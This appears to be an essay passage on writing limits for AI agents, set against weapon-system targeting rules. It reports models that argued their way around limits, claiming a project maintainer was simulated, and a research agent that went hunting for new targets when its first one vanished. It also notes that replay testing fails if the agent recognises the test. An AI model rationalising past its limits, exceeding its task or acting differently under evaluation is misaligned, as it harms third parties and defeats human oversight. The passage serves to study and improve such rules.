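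Specifying limits is both easier and harder when a model can interpret their purpose. Opus 4.7 mostly held back when it read a sign forbidding entry, which a target profile cannot take into account. Rule writers can explain what a limit is for and expect a capable model to apply it to cases they never imagined. But such a model can also argue its way around a limit, a kind of motivated error that a Patriot computer doesn't make when it misclassifies an aircraft. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument that models gave about the maintainer, all of which favoured the conclusion that he was simulated. In one, Mythos 5 noticed that the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was himself an AI.

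Permissible targets are even harder to specify when an agent decides how to carry out its task. Patriot doesn't fire if nothing meets its criteria, but when the research model's target disappeared, the model looked for another one. In replays where Anthropic showed it only unambiguous evidence that the systems it had found were real, the model left them alone every time and then started searching for other targets that might be simulated. People who write rules for such an agent have to cover tasks that can't be completed and state that stopping is acceptable.

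Investigators can also replay an agent's decision, which makes its rules easier to test than a weapon crew's. AISI could return Mythos 5 to the same moment repeatedly and change one part of the summary each time. Nobody could return the officers of the Vincennes to their consoles with the same memories to see what they would have done if someone had read the altitude aloud. A rule writer can test a draft permission by replaying decisions under it and counting how often the agent oversteps it, as long as the agent does not recognise the replay as a test.
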